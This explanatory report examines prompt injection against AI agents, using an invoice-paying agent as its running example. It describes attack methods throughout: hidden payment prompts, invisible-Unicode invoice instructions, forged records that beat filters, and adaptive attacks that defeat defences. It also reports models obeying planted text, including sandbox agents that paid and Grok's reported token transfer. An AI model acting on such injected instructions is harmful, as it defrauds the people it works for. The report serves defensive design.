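The failure rate also depends heavily on how the attack reaches the model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when the attack came directly through chat but a higher one when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The second result is more relevant to a company that processes invoices, because attackers would put their instructions in the invoices.

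In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. This is good news, but it doesn't mean a large improvement in safety generally, because the card describes the model's overall agent safety as broadly comparable to that of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

A single model can also come in several versions. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone reporting a test result needs to specify which of the two they tested.

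In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that the absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Those tests aren't about prompt injection, but the same warning applies to a perfect result on a prompt injection test.

These figures can't replace tests of the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, because results can change a lot between generations. In the competition's rerun of old attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the attacks had been selected for beating the older model, which may explain part of the drop and is another reason to test each new model with new attacks.

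### A $3 licence

Outside the laboratory, the security company Zscaler found websites designed to get AI agents to make small payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes one that poses as documentation for a Python software package. Its makers filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the package would find it. Text outside the visible area says that buying a $3 developer licence can fix an error, and the page's metadata, which search engines use to interpret a site, repeats the claim.

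The attacker wants the agent to pay for access to a service. A coding agent with a payment tool and a small budget is permitted to do this, and it is a fairly ordinary step in programming. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low price might be deliberate, to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

Zscaler built its own agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox. Four of the models paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Llama models. This is evidence that the page can get an agent to pay, but only in a test with no real money.

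Nobody has shown that a real agent paid. The page also accepts cryptocurrency, and the attacker's wallet had received some money, but not in the amount the page requests. Any payment could have come from a person, since human visitors see the same options.

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told models to rank the fake site first and treat it as the official one. A genuine reference helped a great deal, as it did with forged delivery records. When Zscaler gave the models the real DeBank site for comparison, none of the 26 accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was also given other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was given nothing else.

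Zscaler describes its test results as "measurable real-world impact", which overstates what tests in a sandbox can show. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI incident database entry with a machine-written summary, repeats the claim more strongly, saying that the campaigns caused financial losses, although Zscaler's report doesn't identify any victims.

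### Emails with two readers

In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing email written for both a person and their AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email looked like routine internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. For the human reader, it included a password-protected attachment and gave the password in the message.

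The hidden text was written for the assistant and could lead it to describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its inbox summary, so that a recipient who had overlooked the message would go back and open it. An assistant that sorts email has to decide what is urgent, so the attacker only needs it to choose the wrong label.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task, a change to a supplier's payment details. Again, the attacker intended an employee to send the money. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the phishing campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case of an assistant complying.

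### An $88,000 invoice

The campaign closest to the invoice agent's situation came two weeks later. On 22 October, Sublime Security, which protects company email, saw fake invoices for about $88,000 addressed to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the messages, which impersonated a cybersecurity company, used the names of the target's executives, and included invented earlier replies. They also offered a 10% discount that was about to expire, to pressure the reader.

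The hidden instruction told an email agent to forward the message, with the invoice attached, to an accounts payable address at the target's own company. The attacker had written it in invisible Unicode characters that correspond one-to-one to ordinary letters, and had also set them in tiny white type.

The attacker wanted the agent to forward a fake invoice to accounts payable, which is what a good agent should do with a real one. A rule against sending email outside the company wouldn't stop this, nor would checking that the address belonged to the right domain. If the forwarding worked, accounts payable would receive the invoice from a colleague's mailbox instead of from a stranger.

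Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. Trent doesn't mention any model that forwarded the email or any company that paid.

### Getting a filter to answer "benign"

*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reports that almost all of the attacks Sublime sees try to get an AI security tool to return a benign verdict on a malicious email. Such a tool chooses from a very short list of answers, so these attacks are clear examples of prompt injection that aims for a valid but harmful choice.

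Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls these attacks "indirect" and uses "direct" only for text that gets an agent to take an action. By the usual definitions, both kinds are indirect, because the text reaches the model inside an email. Comparisons of counts from different companies need to account for this difference in terminology.

Some hidden text contains no instructions but makes the email as a whole look more innocent to a scanner. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails padded with large amounts of harmless text that the recipient can't see. This is an old trick against ordinary spam filters, so these emails can't all count as attacks on language models. Sublime described a similar tactic in May, and its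 engineer Luke Wescott told IT Brew that the attackers were "seeing what they can get away with".

### Attempts that are hard to count

Microsoft (2026) built a detector for the invisible characters used in the fake invoices, expecting to find instructions to AI models. Instead, it found phishing emails that used the characters only to split up suspicious words, so that filters looking for those words would miss them. Counting every such email as prompt injection would have greatly overstated the problem.

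A simple scan for web pages that address AI agents would also flag some pages written by security researchers. In March, Palo Alto Networks published a report on injections it had found on live web pages, and the report opens by asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them.

Security companies probably also undercount attacks, because they count only those they detect. Plain false statements are especially hard to find, because an email that lies about a second lorry contains nothing hidden. The notes that companies try to plant in assistants' memories and the hidden text in papers and CVs also suggest that attempts are common, but this evidence too consists mostly of counts of text, not of changed decisions.

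### Losses

Proven losses are rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Darktrace sells protection against such attacks, so it has little reason to understate the number.

According to a newsletter from the company FinBox, an attacker disguised a transfer command inside a coding prompt to Grok, xAI's model. Grok followed the command, and a connected bot sent $204,000 in tokens to an outside wallet. The bot was allowed to make transfers, and nobody had stolen a key or broken any code. A vendor's newsletter is weak support for a loss that large. The attacker also seems to have given Grok the command in a prompt, not through a document it was reading for someone else.

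Few losses have been proven, but that is only weak evidence that few have happened. A filter that lets a phishing email through raises no alarm, and a company that pays a fake invoice may well blame the employee who approved it. An investigator needs the model's complete input to find out whether planted text caused the mistake, and many companies may not keep it.

With that input, the investigator could run a small version of the paired test, repeating each condition because a model's answers vary. If the agent paid the invoice in 18 of 20 reruns with the hidden notes and in 1 of 20 without them, the company would have good evidence that the notes caused the payment.

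## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Once the manufacturer knows that hidden notes got an invoice paid, it could filter what the agent reads, check what the agent is about to do, fix the plan in advance, or limit what the payment software accepts. Researchers usually test such defences against planted instructions. The best models now mostly ignore these instructions when they are off topic. Choi and colleagues also tested the defences against forged data, using the same agent throughout.

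### Half of the forgeries work

The researchers tested a GPT-5.2 agent on 96 *AgentDojo* tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel. In 108 attacks, planted text imitated a trusted record, such as an email from a colleague. For comparison, they ran 935 of the benchmark's ordinary instruction injections, which succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence and at most 0.7% with any of the defences. A company that tested only instruction injections would therefore see no reason to add a defence.

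The table shows how often the forged data succeeded, and the agent's utility without an attack where the paper states it.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Input filter (Llama Prompt Guard 2) | Scans incoming text for injections | 50.0% | – |
| Output check (AlignmentCheck) | A model compares each action with the user's request | 45.4% | – |
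| Fixed plan (IsolateGPT) | A planner lists the steps before other agents read anything | 40.7% | – |
| Random field names | Adds unpredictable characters to the names of genuine fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL without policies | Keeps the planner away from untrusted text | 25.0% | – |
| CaMeL, normal setting | Also labels values by source and applies policies | 23.1% | – |
| Policy limits (Progent) | Restricts the tools and values the agent may use | 22.2% | 81.4% |
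| CaMeL, strict setting | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% | 36.5% |

The input filter caught 326 of the 935 planted orders and none of the 108 forgeries, which contain nothing that looks like an order. The fixed plan did slightly better, but its steps still used the values in the forged records. Choi and colleagues suspect that it did better because agents with narrower tasks attended more closely to the structure of the data.

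Progent blocked a forgery when a policy happened to restrict the value that the attacker changed. Its developers had reported much lower attack success rates, between 0.5% and 4.2%, in their own adaptive tests. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, those attacks targeted the model that updates the policies. A forged value that the policy already allows requires no update.

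Random field names stopped attacks that had to imitate one particular field. The attacks that still worked mostly added an item, such as a fake transaction in an account history, to a list that the agent had to total.

CaMeL's normal setting should have done much better than the version without policies, but it stopped only two more attacks because of a software fault. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the software dropped the label marking it as untrusted, so the policies let the value through. Choi and colleagues reported the fault to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the design would perform with working labels.

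The strict setting stopped all 108 attacks, though the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3%. But the agent completed only 35 of the 96 ordinary tasks, compared with 83 when it had no added defence. Random names and Progent each cut the attack success rate by about half or slightly more and lowered utility by three to five points. Random names also don't need a second model. A company that can accept a 20–30% success rate for this kind of attack could use either one, but a company whose agent pays invoices probably can't accept that rate.

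### Checks for leaving the task

The output check allowed 94 of the 108 forgeries because it tests whether an action fits the user's request, and these actions did. If a user wants to reply to the latest email from their manager, replying fits that request even when an attacker forged the manager's name. Similarly, "pay" is one of the answers the manufacturer asked its invoice agent to give.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate defence, in which a second model checks that each proposed tool call uses a tool suited to the agent's role, serves the user's goal, and contains values that match what the user specified. This model never sees the raw outside text, so an attacker can't address it directly. If a call fails, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to correct it. Averaged over the paper's tests, the defence cut the attack success rate to 0.65%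 and reduced utility by 1.45%, though all the attacks were hand-written.

A separate check can help because models often recognise an injection when someone asks about it, but follow it anyway while doing a task. Ying and colleagues saw this in their tests, and *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark built mostly from injections found on live websites, reports the same for some of the models it tested. But the checking model would have little reason to stop the invoice agent. Paying suppliers is part of the agent's role and serves the company's goal, and vendor 217 is the right vendor. To object, the checking model would itself have to compare the invoice with the delivery record.

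*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an even harder case. A user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the document contains the real payee's account and a request for a "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool, at the same point in the task, with details from the same document, so permissions, plans and simple source labels can't distinguish them.

Their own defence works out beforehand which tool calls to expect and where each value should come from. Ordinary software approves calls that match. For any other call, the system calculates

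score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

where each term is between 0 and 1, and a model judges how necessary the call is for the user's task. The system approves calls that score at least 0.8, blocks those at 0.5 or below, and asks the user about the rest.

The score depends heavily on the model's judgement. A money transfer has the maximum risk of 1, so the last term is zero. Suppose its relevance is 0.8 and its source has a rating of only 0.3. If the model considers the transfer fully necessary, the score is 0.08 + 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.81, and the payment goes through.

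Liang and colleagues compared their system with three others on 320 attacks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads:

| Defence | Attack success | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 100% |
| IPIGuard | 2.8% | 42.5% |
| DRIFT | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| ARGUS | 9.7% | 90.0% |
| SIEVE | 5.9% | 97.5% |

These results are good for SIEVE, but under attack it completed 43.8% of users' tasks, slightly fewer than the undefended agent's 47.5%. When an attacker's model was given the scoring rule and rewrote each attack once, the attack success rate rose to 7.5%.

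The 19 attacks that beat SIEVE in the main test all did so because the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions were in an outside document, and the attacker had replaced the document's entire contents. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event, and the attacker had replaced it with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. Nothing the agent could see showed the event's original text. Liang and colleagues point out that even the user might not know it, and that the only remedy is a trusted reference outside the document. The invoice agent has such a reference in the warehouse's records.

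### Attackers who adapt

A defence that blocks every attack in a fixed collection may still fail against an attack designed for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In one of their methods, a model proposes several versions of the planted text, a program scores how close each comes to achieving the attacker's goal, and the model alters the best ones for the next round.

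Two of the defences were prompts, one marking which text is trusted and the other repeating the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks from *AgentDojo* succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human competitors also found 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second. One successful text presented the attacker's steps as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much against this attack, because the planted steps appear to serve that request.

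The 12 defences also included StruQ and a later form of SecAlign, which train the model to ignore planted orders. None of the 12 was robust, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack most likely to beat each defence and gave the attacker plenty of computing power. Their results show that these defences can fail, but not how often they would against a supplier who gets one try per invoice.

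Newer models are harder to attack, but the attackers have improved too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in the Gray Swan competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind researchers then built an attacker from several teams of agents, each starting with a different strategy. Agents in a team test planted texts, share notes on a board, and can look up every team's best attempts.

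The swarm had to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one of the 100 scenarios, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record someone's vital signs. The researchers chose mostly harmless goals like this so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising danger. Their strongest attackers reliably succeeded even against models that had looked robust in earlier tests, and every target resisted less as the attacker became more capable. The Gemini models ran without the extra protections they normally have.

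That result is relevant to the invoice agent, whose wrong answer, "pay", also looks harmless. The evidence is indirect because that answer is on task, unlike the swarm's goals.

*BrowseSafe++* also started from real injections and had an attacker revise them after each failure, using feedback from the target agent. The revised versions succeeded 78.79% of the time on average.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model, using more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was an ordinary program that checked each response before the user received it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

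Such a program can easily search for a known secret, but it can't search for a wrong "pay" in the same way, because a right "pay" is the same word. It has to check the decision against another number, such as the count of pallets received.

### More defences, fewer finished tasks

Since every defence misses something, using several together seems sensible. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 arrangements built from 13 defences, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash on *AgentDojo*. The table shows four of these arrangements. The last column is for attacks the researchers wrote knowing the whole arrangement.

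| Defences | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of fixed attacks | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | – |
| Boundary markers and a restricted set of tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Action check and cleaning of tool results | 50.0% | 0% | 11.0% |
| Text marking, two cleaners and an action check | 5.0% | 0% | 8.0% |

The arrangement with four defences appeared to stop every fixed attack, but it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, and an agent that does so little will rarely do what an attacker wants. Against tailored attacks, it did no better than the simple pair of defences in the second row, which barely reduced utility and used 40% fewer tokens than the undefended agent.

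Of the 38 failed tasks, 30 failed because defences interfered with one another. One defence added marker characters to outside text, including a file's number, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. In another task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me". The markers made the title long enough for a cleaner to examine, and the cleaner deleted "Help" because it looked like an instruction. Preserving the source of each piece of text through the cleaning step raised completion from 5% to 35%, still less than half the undefended agent's rate.

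The researchers also had a model search for attacks, with up to five tries per task. It got past every defence setup it tried, but on only one task in ten or one in eight. The texts it chose often looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details or an updated contact link. If this pattern holds more widely, better defences against injected commands will push attackers towards false facts and forged records, which those defences handle worst.

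CaMeL completed 30% of the same tasks and used almost five times as many tokens as the undefended agent. In attacked runs, it never made a call that could change anything, while the simple pair made at least one in 47.9% of runs. Some of those calls were part of the user's task, so the 47.9% figure overstates the danger.

### Is a complete fix possible?

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company trains an attacking model by trial and error, gives it access to the browser agent's reasoning, and then trains the agent on the attacks that succeed. In one attack found this way, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

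In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C similarly writes that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He advises caution about any product that claims to stop it, and suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

Neither of these is a proof, and both concern models that read instructions and data in one sequence, so they might not hold for a different kind of model. Even a model that never followed an outsider's orders could treat the story about the second lorry as true, so a complete fix for valid but harmful choices would also require a way to tell true statements from false ones.

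Both organisations recommend making attacks harder and limiting what a successful one can do. To limit the damage, David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from someone should have only that person's privileges. A supplier can't approve its own invoice, so an agent that has read the invoice shouldn't be able to approve it either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* similarly states that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action.

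Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, built a variant of the dual-model design along these lines that also intervenes when untrusted data is about to affect a privileged action. No attack succeeded on *AgentDojo*, and the share of tasks the agent completed while resisting attack rose from 27.8% to 55.7%.

### Limiting the damage

The remaining measures assume that the model will sometimes give the wrong answer. OpenAI's March 2026 post recommends asking what controls a human employee would have in the same position, and a new accounts clerk, for example, would have several.

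The most useful defence is to confirm key facts from a source that the attacker can't write to. The source has to be independent in practice. For example, warehouse staff can check a supplier's delivery note by counting the pallets. But if they copy the number from the note, or have another model read it, the company is comparing the supplier's claim with itself.

A cap limits the loss when no such source exists. Suppose the company lets its agent pay up to €500 for small services, such as a repair, without further checks. An attacker could send 100 invoices for €500 each and collect €50,000. A second cap of €2,000 per supplier per month would limit the attacker to four payments. Someone who can register as several suppliers can get around that cap, so the company also needs a cap on total monthly payments or a careful check on new suppliers.

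A delay helps only if someone can catch the problem before it ends. Holding payments for two days is worthwhile if the warehouse finishes its count on the first day, or if the employee who placed the order receives a notice and can object. Otherwise, the company still loses the €18,400, two days later.

It also helps to prefer actions that the company can reverse. A scheduled payment is easy to cancel, but a completed bank transfer often isn't. If the company overpays a regular supplier by €2,400, it can deduct that from the next bill, but a supplier that has disappeared will keep the money.

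David C also recommends logging enough to spot attacks early, since attackers usually need several attempts to get the wording right. For the invoice agent, a supplier whose invoices repeatedly don't match the delivery records would be worth calling, even if every check worked.

### When approval fails

People asked to approve each payment often can't judge the request from what the agent shows them. In Choi and colleagues' attacks on coding agents, the approval messages repeated the attacker's false account or left out the details that mattered. In their comparison of defences, the automated output check referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person, but only one of the 14 warnings identified the forged data as the problem. The other 13 gave unrelated reasons, so a reviewer who investigated the stated reason and found nothing wrong might well approve the action.

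Volume is another problem. *Design Patterns* warns that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. If the manufacturer receives 2,000 invoices a month and a clerk spends one minute on each, approval takes about 33 hours, and nearly every request should be approved. If the software requires approval only for invoices that don't match the records, say 3% of them, the clerk can spend half an hour on each of the 60 and finish in 30 hours.

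The clerk also needs to see where each fact came from. ChatGPT does something like this when it is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. In some of these cases, OpenAI's software shows the user the actual information and asks for confirmation. For the invoice from vendor 217, the screen might look like this:

| Fact | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pallets ordered | 46 | Company's purchase order |
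| Pallets billed | 46 | Supplier's invoice |
| Pallets received | 40 | Warehouse count |
| Reason for the difference | A second lorry | Supplier's invoice, unconfirmed |

Ordinary software should fill in the last column, because a model that has mistaken a forged entry for a real one would confidently give the wrong source. With this screen, the clerk can see that only the supplier has mentioned a second lorry. None of these studies tested how much such a display improves people's decisions, though the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

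### Rebuilding the invoice agent

The manufacturer can use most of these measures together. In the new design, the model reads invoices but no longer chooses between "pay" and "hold":

1. A quarantined model, with no tools and no memory, reads the invoice. It returns an order number from the list of open orders (or "none"), the number of pallets billed, and one of four labels for any explanation: none, late delivery, price, or other.
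2. Ordinary software looks up the order and takes the vendor, the bank account, the price and the quantity from it. If the model returned "none", the invoice goes to a clerk.
3. The software asks the warehouse's own server how many pallets have arrived, and the payment ledger how many the company has already paid for.
4. It calculates how many pallets to pay for now.
5. It schedules the payment for two days later and notifies the employee who placed the order.
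6. It sends any disputed remainder to a clerk, with the source of each fact.

The calculation in step 4 is

pallets to pay for = min(billed, min(ordered, received) − already paid)

For vendor 217, that is min(46, min(46, 40) − 0), or 40 pallets. At €400 each, the software pays €16,000 and sends the clerk a dispute over the remaining €2,400. If a second lorry does arrive, the warehouse's count rises to 46 and the software pays the €2,400, without anyone having to decide whether to believe the supplier.

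The clerk needs a limit too. If no pallets had arrived, the disputed amount would be the full €18,400, and a persuasive story might convince the clerk to release all of it. So the company lets clerks accept each supplier's word for at most €2,500 a month. Above that, the warehouse has to correct its count before a clerk can release the money.

Outside text can still affect four things:

| What the text can change | Worst outcome | Cost to the company |
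|---|---|---|
| Number of pallets billed | The software pays for pallets that arrived but that the supplier hasn't billed yet, or pays too little for now | No lasting loss |
| Order number | The software pays for goods received on a different order, earlier than necessary | About €66 for €16,000 paid 30 days early, at 5% interest a year |
| Label for the explanation | The dispute goes to the wrong clerk | Staff time and a late payment |
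| The clerk's opinion | The clerk believes in a second lorry that never existed | €2,400 on this invoice, and at most €2,500 per supplier per month |

The original agent could have paid the full €18,400 for an empty lorry, and more on a larger invoice. The new one pays nothing in that case unless a clerk steps in, and then at most €2,500. These limits depend on accurate records. A dishonest employee could enter a false delivery, or a supplier could send 40 pallets of the wrong packaging and get paid before anyone opened them, but a supplier can't cause either problem by putting text in an invoice.

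The new design is also less flexible and takes more work to build. Someone has to connect the order system, the warehouse and the ledger, and an honest supplier whose pallets the warehouse miscounts will have to wait to be paid. Most of the design is three-way matching, a much older accounting practice of comparing the order, the delivery and the invoice before paying. The model adds the ability to read invoices in any layout and to sort the disputes.

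Warehouse staff can't count a delivery of electricity, legal advice or repairs. The company could check the electricity bill against its own meter, and ask whoever hired the lawyer or the repair firm to confirm the work. For services too small to be worth checking, it would have to rely on caps. With the limits of €500 per invoice and €2,000 per month, a dishonest repair firm could still take €24,000 in a year if nobody looked at the total.
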